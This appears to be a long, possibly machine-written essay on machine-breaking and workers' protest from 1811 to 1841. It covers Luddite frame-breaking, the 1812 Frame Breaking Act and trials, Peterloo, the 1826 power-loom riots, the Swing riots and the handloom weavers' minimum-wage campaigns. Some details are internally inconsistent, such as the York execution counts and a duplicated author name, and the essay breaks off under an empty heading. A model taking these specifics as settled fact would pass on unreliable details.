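The knitters broke frames mainly to pressure employers over rates and cut-ups. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, considers this the most common motive in the early Midlands attacks. At first, knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, only removed wires, which disabled the frames without lasting damage. The hosiers would not compromise, and on 11 March 1811 a crowd at Arnold broke 50 frames. Two weeks later a public meeting of hosiers condemned the violence but recommended paying the "old prices" for fully fashioned work. According to Randall, the agreement seems to have held over the summer. It broke down as trade worsened, and by November knitters were breaking frames again.

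Yorkshire's croppers trimmed the raised surface of woollen cloth with hand shears. History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* explains that shearing frames and gig mills were replacing this skilled work, and the croppers wanted the machines gone. One letter gave a Mr Smith, near Holmfirth, a week to take down his shearing frames before 300 men came to destroy them. In April 1812 a large armed party attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright held them off, and two attackers died. Later that month four men ambushed and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

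In Lancashire and Cheshire the targets included power looms. A letter to Thomas Garside of Stockport threatened to burn down his factory unless he removed the machines that prepared warps for steam-driven weaving within seven days. On 14 April rioters at Stockport set fire to a Mr Goodwin's house and destroyed his steam looms. On 20 April several thousand people attacked Daniel Burton's factory at Middleton, where troops killed four of them, according to an early account in History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*. Rioters returned the next day and burned down Emanuel Burton's house. On 24 April a crowd burned a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton.

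Food prices were causing riots in Manchester at the same time. Hunger probably brought more people into the Lancashire crowds than machinery did, since Britain had only one power loom for every 88 handloom weavers in 1813. For most weavers the power loom was still a threat to future work.

### The frame-breaking law of 1812

On 14 February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, asked the Commons to make frame breaking punishable by death. According to Hansard, he said rioters had broken nearly 1,000 frames. In less than four weeks the government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, more than it had ever needed for a local disturbance. The soldiers had caught very few people. Many frames stood in isolated houses, where a small group could break them quietly and leave within minutes. In one case the breakers destroyed frames within sight of the troops.

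Under an Act of 1788, frame breaking was already punishable by 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Ryder thought that people who did not fear transportation would fear death. Opponents replied that nobody had yet been tried under the Act during these disturbances, so the House could not know whether it was a deterrent. They also warned that juries were reluctant to convict, and witnesses to give evidence, when the penalty was death. The town of Nottingham had organised its inhabitants into patrols of 50, and members said that no frames had been broken there for a month. This suggested that a better chance of catching offenders might work without a harsher penalty.

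Several members wanted a committee to investigate first. Nottingham's MP described masters who paid in overpriced goods, so that a wage of 20 shillings was worth perhaps 15. Spencer Perceval, by then prime minister as well as Chancellor of the Exchequer, answered that masters and workmen were the best judges of their own bargains. He asked whether a committee could reopen the markets of Europe if a decline in trade had caused the knitters' distress. He was prepared to accept that the distress was real, but thought Parliament could deal only with the riots.

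The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords. Some peers also entered a formal protest, which Hansard prints. They objected that the bill applied the death penalty indiscriminately to a list of offences copied from an Act that had never carried it. The bill became law on 20 March. Under *The Frame Breaking Act*, a person could hang for:

- breaking a stocking or lace frame, or damaging it with intent to make it useless;
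- destroying the work on a frame;
- forcing a way into a building with intent to do either.

The Act also put pressure on knitters who rented their frames, some of whom were probably helping the breakers. Anyone with another person's frame at home had to tell the owner about any damage within 24 hours, if the owner or an agent lived within 12 miles, and tell a magistrate within 48 hours. Anyone who failed to report it could be fined or imprisoned.

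The Act expired in March 1814. Parliament replaced the death penalty with transportation for life, then restored it in 1817 for three years. None of these laws covered power looms or the croppers' machines, but older laws already made some attacks on woollen, silk and cotton manufacture capital crimes.

### The trials at Lancaster and York

The government held special trials in the disturbed counties instead of waiting for the judges' regular visits. At Lancaster, the court sentenced eleven men to seven years' transportation for giving or taking unlawful oaths, and eight people to death. The Luddite Bicentenary blog, which reprints documents of the period, lists the offences in *The convicted prisoners are sentenced at Lancaster Special Commission* (2012). All eight were hanged on 13 June 1812, and one was sixteen, according to History Workshop's *Radical Objects*.

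Three men were hanged at York in January 1813 for Horsfall's murder. The court then sentenced fifteen more to death, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *Baron Thomson passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013). One of them, John Lumb, had his sentence commuted to transportation for life. Six other men were sentenced to seven years' transportation for offences involving oaths, and thirteen went free because the prosecution dropped their cases.

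| Offence | Hanged at Lancaster, 1812 | Hanged at York, 1813 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a mill | 4 | 5 |
| Murder | 0 | 3 |
| Taking arms, money or goods from houses | 0 | 9 |
| Taking food from a shop or cart | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **17** |

Only nine of these 25 people were executed for attacking a mill, and none for breaking a stocking frame. One of the four condemned over food was Hannah Smith, a woman in her fifties who had helped a crowd take butter from a cart. The judge, Baron Thomson, told the prisoners at York that it was a "strange delusion" to think machinery harmed workers in the woollen trade. A cropper who had lost his job to a shearing frame had good reason to disagree, even if cheaper cloth eventually created jobs for others.

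Attacks became much rarer after the York trials. About 12,000 troops had served in the disturbed counties by then, and food prices and trade were also changing, so the executions may not have been the main reason.

### Spies and the Pentrich rising

Britain had no national police force, so magistrates paid informers to join workers' and reformers' secret meetings. Workers knew this and took oaths of secrecy partly to protect themselves. Most of the men transported from Lancaster had threatened to shoot Holland Bowden, whom they suspected of spying, unless he took an oath. The oaths were themselves an offence, which prosecutors could prove without showing that anyone had damaged a machine.

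Some spies encouraged the plots they reported. Navickas's *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising* describes W. J. Richards, known as Oliver, who toured the Midlands and the North in 1817 telling reformers that 70,000 men in London were waiting for a signal to rise. On the night of 9 June, about 200 knitters, stonemasons and labourers set out from Pentrich and nearby villages in Derbyshire, expecting other towns to join them. Magistrates arrested them the next morning. A court found 23 men guilty of high treason. Three were hanged and fourteen were transported to Australia.

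Five days after the arrests, the *Leeds Mercury* revealed that the government had been paying Oliver. Sympathetic MPs raised the matter in Parliament, but ministers refused an inquiry. The Pentrich marchers intended a rebellion, but it is much less clear that they would have marched that night without Oliver's promises.

### Peterloo and the demand for the vote

Parliament had refused weavers a minimum wage and had passed the Corn Law of 1815, which kept out cheap foreign grain to protect farm prices. Reformers blamed both decisions on the landowners' hold over Parliament. On this view, Parliament had to be reformed before another petition for better pay was likely to succeed.

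The argument gained support as petitions and strikes failed. In March 1817 several thousand men, many of them weavers, set out from Manchester to take petitions to the Prince Regent in London, carrying blankets for sleeping on the road. Troops and magistrates stopped nearly all of them. Weavers went on strike again in 1818, without lasting success.

On 16 August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to hear the reformer Henry Hunt. The town still had no MP of its own. Handloom weavers and their families had walked in from the surrounding towns. Their banners demanded votes, secret ballots and an end to the Corn Law. The magistrates ordered Hunt's arrest and sent in the local yeomanry, part-time cavalry drawn largely from the area's better-off tradesmen and manufacturers. The yeomanry struck at people with their sabres, and regular cavalry then cleared the field.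 At least fifteen people died and several hundred were injured. Newspapers soon called it Peterloo, in mocking reference to Waterloo four years earlier.

The government sent the magistrates the Prince Regent's thanks and refused a public inquiry. Hunt went to prison for two and a half years. In December, Parliament passed the Six Acts, which banned most political meetings of more than 50 people, taxed cheap political papers and increased the penalties for seditious writing. The acts also outlawed military-style drilling, let magistrates search for weapons and sped up some trials.

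The crowd at Peterloo had broken no machines, yet more people died there than in any of the attacks on mills in 1812, so protesting peacefully did not guarantee better treatment. The killings also gave workers and middle-class reformers a shared grievance, as no dispute over the price of a piece of cloth had.

### The power-loom riots of 1826

A banking crisis in late 1825 led to a deep slump in the cotton trade. Of Bolton's 6,000 handloom weavers, 1,500 were out of work in 1826 and another 1,500 had only half their usual work. East Lancashire depended on the trade even more. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* estimates that about 60,000 of the area's 150,000 people were handloom weavers, earning between five and eight shillings a week when they had work.

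Ministers knew food was short. Walsh's *The Lancashire “Rising” of 1826* quotes a letter from early April in which William Huskisson, the minister in charge of trade, warned Robert Peel, then Home Secretary, that potatoes and oats, the main foods of the poorest people, were alarmingly scarce. Peel's father was the manufacturer who had opposed the minimum-wage bill of 1808.

On 24 April thousands of people gathered on a hill near Accrington and set out to destroy every power loom in east Lancashire. Over the next few days they marched from town to town, generally leaving other property alone. Scott (2026), in *The Weavers’ Uprising and Chatterton Massacre*, counts more than 1,100 broken looms and attacks on 38 mills. Older accounts list 21 mills but also put the number of broken looms above 1,000. The people arrested at Blackburn included labourers, a farmer, a butcher and even power-loom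 weavers, so support extended beyond one trade. One young weaver recalled that some of the soldiers sent to stop the marchers gave them their own sandwiches.

On the third day, a magistrate at Chatterton read part of the Riot Act to a crowd of at least 3,000, and riflemen opened fire soon afterwards, killing at least six people, including a woman, Mary Simpson. *Remembering the 1826 Weavers Uprising in East Lancashire* (Scott, 2022) reports that the soldiers fired 600 bullets in fifteen minutes, whereas the later work gives a range of 400 to 600. Scott chairs a committee that commemorates the rising and calls the shooting a massacre. The survivors regrouped and broke more looms. The riots ended after magistrates swore in special constables, who arrested about 20 of the leaders at night.

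By Scott's count, the court at Lancaster condemned 41 people to death. A broadside (a printed news sheet) held by the National Library of Scotland gives 42 (35 men and seven women). The difference might be Thomas Ashworth, one of the condemned, who died that September, apparently of a heart attack. Nobody was hanged, but ten were transported to Australia and the others went to prison. The judge acknowledged the "great pressure of distress" in the country, which Baron Thomson had not done when sentencing the rioters of 1812. Peel, however, insisted that rioters receive none of the charitable relief then being raised in London.

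Some local manufacturers tried to solve the pay problem themselves by agreeing on a standard rate for weavers. They admitted it was a "starvation" wage, but other manufacturers paid even less and undercut them. Those who had agreed on the rate then asked Huskisson to make a minimum legally binding. He refused, calling it "a vain and hazardous attempt" to put the law between workers and employers. Masters around Bolton had described the same difficulty in 1808.

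The riots did not stop the spread of power looms. Britain's total nearly quadrupled between 1820 and 1829, and the 1,100 looms that rioters broke equalled 8% of the 1820 total and 2% of the 1829 total. Some mill owners may have delayed installing power looms, but the national figures show no lasting effect.

### Swing riots and threshing machines

The cotton districts faced slumps, high food prices and new looms at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much machines contributed to unrest there. Better evidence comes from the countryside. From August 1830 farm labourers and craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, attacks on officials and the destruction of machinery. They often sent threats in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Their best-known target was the threshing machine, which separated grain from its husks. Threshing by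 hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine increased output per worker about fivefold.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots of 1830 to 1832. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, and added machines recorded in agricultural surveys. They matched these with a database of the riots built from newspapers and court records. The data cover 9,674 parishes, which were small districts in England and Wales.

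Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. This difference doesn't prove that machines caused riots, because poverty or large farms might have encouraged both. Farmers might also have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, in which case the comparison would understate the machines' effect.

To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers usually preferred to grow wheat on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines for reasons that had nothing to do with how angry their labourers were. The calculation has three steps, each adjusted for population, occupations and other differences between parishes:

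1. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines, on average, than a parish with none.
2. It also had 0.218 fewer riots.
3. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one machine: 0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

A second version, which also allows for differences between regions, gives 6.6. These effects are very large, given that the average parish had only 0.31 riots. In a simple comparison without the soil method, each machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots.

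The larger estimates may overstate the effect of each machine because most machines never appeared in an advertisement. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these (11%) had advertisements mentioning one. If advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, 6.4 riots per recorded machine would mean only about 0.7 per actual machine (6.4 × 0.11). Even with this rough correction, the figure is more than twice the average number of riots in a parish.

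The method also fails if soil affected unrest other than through threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth found no clear relationship between heavy soil and poor relief, population density, occupations or riots before 1830. Earlier riots were rare, so the check on riots could have missed a small difference. The study gives good evidence that threshing machines helped cause the riots, but weaker evidence about how many riots each machine caused.

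The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the more distant half. Labourers who could find work in a town had less reason to riot. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept cows or sheep. The soil method is too imprecise for these smaller groups, so both findings rest on simple comparisons, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. The findings are compatible with the 1826 riots in industrial Lancashire, where the mills were nearby but a slump had left them with few jobs.

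Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an earlier version of the study, reports in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas affected by the riots. If so, the violence did at least delay the machines. But the claim does not appear in the abstract or main text of the article published in 2020, so it should not count as an established result.

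### Silk weavers in Lyon

In France, silk workers won a minimum rate and then fought to keep it. About 8,000 master weavers in Lyon worked at home for some 1,400 merchants, under a system much like Lancashire's. In October 1831, after a fall in demand cut their pay, they asked the prefect, the government's chief local official, to help them negotiate. On 26 October, representatives of both sides agreed a fixed scale of rates, to be enforced by a labour court. But 104 merchants refused to pay these rates, arguing that the scale violated the freedom of trade established by the French Revolution.

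On 21 November the weavers revolted, and within two days they controlled Lyon, France's second city. The fighting killed about 170 people. The rebels had no plan for governing the city, because most of them only wanted the agreed rate. The government sent 20,000 soldiers, who entered Lyon on 3 December without a fight. It cancelled the rate and dismissed the prefect, though the courts acquitted all eleven workers who stood trial.

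Lyon's weavers had the support of a local official, a negotiated rate and, briefly, control of the city. They still lost, because the national government would not enforce the rate against merchants who rejected it. British weavers also faced a national government that would not enforce rates, and they had much less local power.

### What violence won and what it cost

Machine breaking could quickly frighten employers into agreeing to raise pay. The Nottingham hosiers recommended the old prices within two weeks of the attack at Arnold, and Lancashire manufacturers agreed a standard rate after the riots of 1826. Neither agreement lasted, because employers who had not joined did not have to follow it. Rioters could not police hundreds of employers for years without a law, and none of the riots led Parliament to pass one.

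Violence could also drive work away. At Loughborough in June 1816, sixteen men broke more than 50 lace-making machines at John Heathcot's factory. Heathcot's firm had cut wages by a third and was rumoured to be moving to Devon. Seven men were hanged for their part in the attack. Navickas reports that the attack pushed Heathcot into moving to Devon, which left the local knitters worse off.

Repression also hurt the government. It tied up thousands of soldiers during a war with France, and the use of Oliver damaged trust in the magistrates and the Home Office. Peterloo gave reformers a cause that outlived the Six Acts. Rural unrest may have had a larger political effect than the attacks in the textile districts. Caprettini and Voth cite research that connects the Swing riots with the parliamentary reform of 1832.

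The evidence that violence also ruined the workers' chances in Parliament is weak. In 1812, at the height of the disturbances, a committee of framework knitters led by Gravenor Henson spent more than five months lobbying for a bill to regulate their trade. The bill passed the Commons, which no weavers' proposal for a minimum wage had done, but the House of Lords rejected it on 24 July. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the debate, in which none of the four speakers mentioned frame breaking and three praised the motives behind the bill. Lord Lauderdale objected that a minimum wage would lead masters to dismiss their workmen, as MPs had in 1808, before the Luddite attacks began. Lord Sidmouth, by then Home Secretary, hoped that nobody would ever bring such a principle before the Lords again.

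## Wage-board plans and official inquiries, 1823 to 1841

After the repeals of 1813 and 1814, weavers who wanted a legal minimum wage needed a new Act of Parliament. Over the next twenty years they and their supporters redesigned the plan several times, often to meet MPs' objections. They first asked Parliament to set a rate, then proposed that masters and weavers agree on one, and later that officials calculate it from what the largest manufacturers already paid.

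### Machinery and compensation in 1823

On 30 May 1823 the Commons received a petition from hand weavers in and around Stockport asking for a minimum wage. The weavers also complained that improved machinery was taking their work and, according to Hansard, asked for compensation. Mr Attwood, who presented the petition, supported neither a minimum wage nor the complaint about machines. But he thought their request for compensation deserved a better answer than the usual remark that machinery enriched the whole community, which the weavers did not deny.

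Mr Philips thought the weavers had exaggerated their distress. He said that food was cheap, poor rates had fallen, and people who managed machines earned more than hand workers. Those higher earnings did little to help the weavers who had to compete with machine workers.

The economist David Ricardo, then an MP, accepted that machinery could hurt workers generally, because it could put people out of work faster than the demand for labour grew. He still opposed any law against machines, since foreign manufacturers would keep using them and undersell British goods. He told workers to reduce the supply of labour through "a little forethought, a little prudence", apparently meaning smaller families. Even if workers had followed this advice, it could not have reduced the number of weavers for many years.

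### The Norwich plans of 1827 and 1828

In May 1827 more than 10,000 Norwich weavers proposed a way to set a rate without Parliament choosing the figure. The masters of Norwich and the surrounding district would meet to vote on a rate, and if the weavers approved the majority's choice, the law would bind the minority as well. Some masters sent a similar petition, probably because, like masters around Bolton in 1808, they wanted protection from competitors who paid less.

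One MP warned the weavers' delegates that masters who disliked the rate would move their capital to a town without such a law. The delegates accepted the point and asked for an Act covering the whole kingdom instead. According to Hansard, another member treated this wider request as proof of how little the plan could achieve. A third was willing to pass a bill for one session, but only to quiet the weavers' minds.

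In 1828 silk weavers at Norwich asked for a committee of masters and workmen to fix their wages. Mr Bernal said they only wanted power for the two sides to meet and arrange a rate. Charles Grant opposed the plan. He said that people earning 15 to 20 shillings a week hardly needed the House's pity, and that they were asking for a legal minimum wage under another name. Grant described the request more accurately, because masters and workmen had been free to meet since the repeal of the Combination Acts and needed Parliament only to make the result binding.

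Mr Monck pointed out that Parliament had already interfered between masters and workers by banning payment in goods and limiting children's working hours. Hansard also records that a Mr Wood supported an inquiry because it might cure the weavers of their "delusions" about a minimum wage. Other opponents of a minimum later supported inquiries for the same reason. The House left the petitions from both years on the table.

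### Full work and low pay

John Fielden, the MP for Oldham, was a manufacturer who employed many handloom weavers. On 2 April 1833 he gave the House of Commons the results of a survey of 35 townships in the textile districts, in which visitors called on 8,362 poor families. These families included 26,234 people who were able to work, of whom 23,947 (91%) had work. They earned an average of about 3s 8½d a week. After paying for rent, fuel, light and the wear of their tools, the families had about 1s 3d a head each week for food and clothing.

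Fielden had told the visitors to choose families whose wages came to no more than 2s 6d a head, so the survey did not measure average pay in these places. George Wood, another MP, objected that it relied on the families' own statements and that the visitors had made it in January, when wages were lowest and the fewest people had work. But choosing poor families and visiting in January should also have made unemployment look worse. Since few of the people surveyed were out of work, their poverty came mainly from low rates of pay.

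Fielden blamed competition between masters. He told the House that his firm paid at least seven shillings for one kind of mill work while a neighbouring firm paid five, and that his firm would have to match the lower price or give up the business. According to Hansard, he also said that weavers around Rochdale were very poor even though their kind of cloth faced little competition from power looms.

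### Maxwell's case for an inquiry

On 15 May 1834 John Maxwell moved for a select committee on the weavers' distress. He wanted Parliament to give legal force to price agreements between a majority of masters and a majority of weavers. His proposal was close to the Norwich plan. He defended it by comparing it with the Commons, where the minority had to accept the majority's decision.

Maxwell described a recent price war in which the rate for weaving an ell of cloth (a little over a yard) fell from 7d to 3½d in ten or twelve days. The manufacturers lost sales because buyers stopped ordering until they knew how low the price would go. If this was typical, a minimum rate could have helped manufacturers as well as weavers. But Maxwell gave only one example and did not name the firms.

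Charles Poulett Thomson, for the government, replied that a committee would raise false hopes and that it was too late in the session to start one. He offered to support a general inquiry into wages the next year. According to Hansard, fewer than 50 members were present, and the House adjourned the debate.

When it resumed, Sir Daniel Sandford, the MP for Paisley, proposed local wage boards, which weavers called boards of trade. Masters and workmen would sit on each board with people from outside the industry, who would settle their disagreements. The boards would raise or lower the minimum as demand for cloth changed. Magistrates had once set legal rates for London's silk weavers in Spitalfields, but Sandford thought magistrates might know nothing about the trade.

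Sandford's evidence came from a voluntary scheme at Paisley. In 1829 manufacturers there agreed minimum prices for two or three common kinds of work, as a standard for the rest. All of them signed the agreement, and a committee checked that they kept to it. They raised the prices in 1830. In 1833 they extended the agreement for a year without collecting new signatures, so that by 1834 it had "no existence, except in the public mind".

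*Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands* (1881), by the German economist Adolf Held, reprints a Paisley witness's evidence to the select committee. The town had nearly 200 manufacturers. A few strongly supported the price tables, very few opposed them, and most paid the matter little attention. Ten refused to sign at first, but Held shows that they had all joined by the time of the inquiry. The witness knew of no dispute over an attempt to pay less in the trimmings trade, which had used a table for three years.

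The scheme's weakness was that nothing bound a manufacturer who no longer saw any advantage in it. Maxwell admitted that masters at Paisley and Glasgow had sometimes broken their agreements, and that weavers had made them comply again by refusing to work for them. This was easier in a town than in scattered villages, where many weavers never met their employers. Paisley is good evidence that price tables could work where most masters accepted them, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a law imposed them on unwilling masters.

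Colonel Torrens, an MP for Bolton, doubted that wage boards would help but voted for the inquiry. He argued that when new machinery made a country richer, the country was "bound, in some shape or other" to assist the people it impoverished. He compared the handloom to poor farmland, and thought that since Parliament protected farmers on such land from cheap foreign grain, it could hardly refuse to hear the weavers. Hansard records that the House appointed the committee by 70 votes to 42, against the government's wishes.

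### Who sat on the committees, and whom they heard

Maxwell chaired the committee, and Fielden both sat on it and gave evidence. They called witnesses who sympathised with the weavers. Lord Dudley Stuart later told the House that only two of the many witnesses had opposed the principle of a wage bill. That is weaker support for the bill than it sounds, because the bill's advocates had chosen most of the witnesses.

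Opponents could have attended the first committee and questioned its witnesses, but many stayed away. In March 1835, Maxwell presented the petition from 12,000 weavers at Perth and asked for a second committee. Alexander Baring, the President of the Board of Trade, who had spoken against the bill of 1808, said he had been a member of the first committee but had not attended because he thought it could do little or nothing for the weavers. He still expected no benefit from an inquiry but did not oppose the motion, and Hansard records no vote.

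John Bowring, a member who disagreed with the second committee's report, said that only 25 of the committee's 67 members were present to decide on it, and that they approved it by 15 votes to 10. By that count, fewer than a quarter of the members voted for the report. Maxwell said that only four had objected to the principle of the bill, so he and Bowring may have been counting different votes.

The first committee found that the weavers had not exaggerated their distress, and that its extent was hard to believe. The report debated in 1835 gave five causes:

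1. more machinery;
2. heavy taxes left over from the war with France;
3. changes to the currency, which had made those taxes harder to pay;
4. exports of British yarn, which foreign weavers made into competing cloth;
5. competition among manufacturers working for low profits.

Poulett Thomson, back in office by July 1835, asked how a minimum wage could remedy any of these. It could do nothing about the first four, but it was aimed directly at the fifth, because it would stop manufacturers from cutting wages to lower their prices.

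### Taxes on machines and other remedies

Some members of the committee wanted to go further than a minimum wage. Bowring said that William Gillon, the member for Falkirk, would have taxed machines heavily enough that hand labour cost no more than machine labour. Supporters of this idea thought the existing taxes favoured machines, because a weaver had to earn enough to buy taxed food and other necessities, which a power loom did not need. Maxwell agreed that the taxes were unfair. In 1834 he told the House that one person with a power loom did the work of three handloom weavers, and that the petitioners had a right to ask for a tax on machines but had not done so.

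Bowring opposed a tax on power looms, but he thought its supporters were more consistent than those who wanted only a minimum wage. A law that raised the price of handloom cloth alone would give manufacturers more reason to buy power looms. The bill that followed neither taxed power looms nor limited their number. It was meant to stop masters from undercutting one another. According to Hansard, Fielden had told the House in March 1834 that power looms were not to blame for the weavers' distress.

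Thomas Attwood wanted to change the currency, Mr Hardy wanted to stop exports of wool and yarn, and several MPs wanted to repeal the Corn Laws so that weavers could buy cheaper food. Maxwell later suggested a duty on exported cotton yarn, better trade treaties, and a cut in the stamp duty on apprenticeship papers from 25 shillings to five. Gillon reminded the government that Parliament had voted £20 million to slave owners in the West Indies when it abolished slavery, and offered to support the same sum for the weavers. He was probably trying to embarrass ministers who said nothing could be done, since he also urged them to accept Maxwell's bill.

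### How the minimum-wage bill would have worked

Fielden gave the committee a draft bill in 1834 and said that it followed the same principle as plans from Bolton and Glasgow, according to Held. Maxwell asked for leave to introduce a bill in July 1835. The House refused, so it never examined the text, which may have differed from the draft. The draft covered handloom weavers of silk, wool, cotton and linen throughout the United Kingdom. It set out these steps:

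1. The government would send forms to a local official, such as a churchwarden or constable, in every parish or township where manufacturers gave out handloom work. The official had 30 days to reply.
2. For each kind of cloth, the official would report the rates paid by the largest manufacturers. He would include the smallest number of firms that together made half of that cloth. The firms, their weavers or both had to give him signed statements of the rates.
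3. Within another 30 days, the government would take the best-paying majority of these firms and average their rates. With five firms it would use the highest three rates. With four it would also use the highest three. If there were only two firms it would average both, and if there was only one it would use that firm's rate.
4. The result would be the lowest rate that any manufacturer could pay for that cloth in that township for the next three months.
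5. The government would repeat the calculation every three months.

Held prints the rules for collecting the rates and choosing the firms, and Held those for setting and publishing the minimum.

Suppose a township makes 1,000 pieces of one kind of calico a week. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Manufacturer | Pieces a week | Rate per piece |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 6s 0d |
| B | 120 | 5s 6d |
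| C | 100 | 5s 0d |
| D | 80 | 4s 6d |
| E | 70 | 4s 0d |
| Ten smaller firms together | 480 | 3s 6d |

The four largest firms make 450 pieces, which is less than half. Adding E brings the total to 520, so the official reports the rates of A to E. Three firms are a majority of five, and the three best payers are A, B and C:

(6s 0d + 5s 6d + 5s 0d) ÷ 3 = 16s 6d ÷ 3 = 5s 6d

The draft did not say whether larger firms should count for more in the average, so this example gives each firm equal weight. Every firm in the township would have to pay at least 5s 6d. A and B already do, but the ten smaller firms would have to raise their rate by 57%. The minimum is well above the average rate before the law, about 4s 4½d across all 1,000 pieces, because the example assumes that the largest firms pay best. If large firms paid badly, the same method could produce a low minimum.

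Now suppose that A keeps paying 6s and everyone else pays exactly 5s 6d. Three months later the calculation gives a higher figure:

(6s 0d + 5s 6d + 5s 6d) ÷ 3 = 17s 0d ÷ 3 = 5s 8d

Under these rules the minimum could rise but not fall while every firm obeyed it, because no rate in the next calculation could be lower than the current minimum. Sandford had wanted wage boards that could lower the rate when demand fell. Fielden's draft replaced the boards with a calculation, which avoided arguments between masters and men but made it harder to respond to a slump. Unlike the Norwich plan of 1827, it also gave weavers no chance to approve the rate.

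The draft required local officials to sell weavers signed lists of the minimum rates, and the government to publish the rates in the *London Gazette*, its official newspaper, so that a weaver could prove what a master owed. It also set up a procedure for disputes, including those over changes to the length of a piece, the thickness of the yarn or the closeness of the weave. This was because masters might change the cloth instead of the price, as they had when they lengthened the piece before 1808.

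### The vote of July 1835

On 28 July 1835 the House refused Maxwell leave to introduce the bill by 129 votes to 41. Supporters argued that Parliament already protected other people's incomes. Mr Robinson thought it "most absurd" to fix a minimum wage, but he asked whether the House had not already fixed a minimum price for corn, and said he would vote for the bill unless ministers offered another remedy. Maxwell said that weavers could not easily change jobs, because there were already too many farm workers and trade unions kept newcomers out of other trades.

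William Williams, the MP for Coventry, complained that ministers were rejecting a bill they had not read. He said it left the power to set wages with the manufacturers. This was partly true of Fielden's draft, which used the rates manufacturers had chosen to pay, but the resulting rates would still have bound every other master. Emerson Tennent, who sat for Belfast, was not convinced by all of Maxwell's arguments but supported the motion. He remembered weavers there earning 15 to 25 shillings for eight or ten hours' work a day. Now a whole family working 14 to 16 hours a day earned between 3s 10d and 6s a week.

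Poulett Thomson said that if Parliament fixed wages in one trade, it would have to fix them in every other, and then fix the prices of goods. Joseph Hume thought the law might make a manufacturer pay 6s 6d instead of 5s 6d, but could not make the public pay more for the cloth. Edward Baines expected farm labourers to ask for a minimum wage next. In March 1834 Baines had thought wage boards worth serious consideration, partly because he hoped they would keep trade unions from forming.

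Bowring gave the most detailed argument against Fielden's bill. He asked whether a starving weaver would refuse work at nine shillings if the legal rate was ten. He said that masters at Coventry had agreed a table of prices and broken it within a week. When the law fixed rates at Spitalfields, weavers there received between 4s 8d and 5s 3d for work that cost 3s to 3s 6d at Manchester, and much of the trade left. The Spitalfields case was a good argument against a local minimum but a weaker one against the bill, which covered the whole kingdom, although rates could still have differed between townships.

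Bowring also feared that two or three manufacturers could use the bill to lower wages by agreeing to report low rates. Under Fielden's draft they could have done this before the first calculation, but after that they could not have lowered the minimum without breaking the law.

Bowring's example from India was harder to answer. British power-loom cloth had ruined the cotton weavers of Dacca, in Bengal. The United States bought nearly 800,000 pieces of Indian cotton cloth in 1800 and fewer than 4,000 in 1830. Bowring asked whether any wage law could have saved those weavers. Hansard prints his speech from a corrected version, which is one reason it is fuller than the others. Fielden spoke at length for the motion, but the reporter could not hear him.

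### From a wage bill to an inquiry

Maxwell then proposed a weaker bill that would only publish the prices paid for weaving, so that weavers in remote places could find out what others earned. Poulett Thomson said he would let Maxwell introduce the bill but would vote against it later. Maxwell refused to wait and moved it as an amendment to a motion to adjourn the House. Hansard's *hand loom weavers* records that he lost by 82 votes to 39. Some members said they objected only to the timing, so the vote is a poor measure of opposition to publishing prices.

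By 4 July 1837 Maxwell was asking for a royal commission, which, unlike a select committee of MPs, could send investigators to the weaving districts. Poulett Thomson objected that MPs had already spent two years on the subject and that a commission could learn nothing more. The House nevertheless voted for one by 53 to 45. Hansard prints the two lists of names under the wrong headings, but the totals and tellers show that Poulett Thomson and other ministers were on the losing side. Thomas Wakley voted for the commission even though he thought that regulating wages could never help workers. Supporters of an inquiry did not have to agree on a remedy, which probably explains why the motion passed when the wage bill had failed.

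### The Royal Commission

The economist Nassau Senior chaired the commission, and the other members were the banker Samuel Jones Loyd, William Hickson and J. Leslie. None of them was a handloom weaver. The commission began slowly, and in March 1838 Gillon complained that an investigator had only just started work, more than eight months after the vote. He also understood that witnesses in Lancashire were not being paid for lost time, which would have discouraged the poorest weavers from testifying. According to Hansard, Poulett Thomson blamed the delay on the difficulty of bringing the commissioners together.

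The commission eventually used nine assistant commissioners, who studied districts in England, Scotland, Wales and Ireland. Two of them also went to the continent, and the commission's secretary, Joseph Fletcher, reported on the Midlands. The reports appeared in 1839 and 1840. The inquiry was much wider than those of the select committees, and it did not depend on witnesses chosen by Maxwell and Fielden. But the commission's members were no more neutral about wage regulation than Maxwell was. Some of the final report's argument also predated the evidence, because Senior reused parts of an unpublished study of trade unions and strikes that he had written ten years earlier.

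The commissioners signed the final report on 19 February 1841. They concluded that weavers were badly paid because there were too many of them for the work available. They rejected a legal minimum because ordering masters to pay more would not increase the demand for handwoven cloth. They advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Hickson, in a separate report of 1840, also recommended repealing the Corn Laws and setting up a national system of education.

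Poulett Thomson had already told the House in December 1837 that weavers were poor because there were too many of them. The commission supported his view with far more evidence, but the size of the surplus did not by itself explain why masters could cut rates so far when most weavers had work, as Fielden's survey found.

### Delay and information

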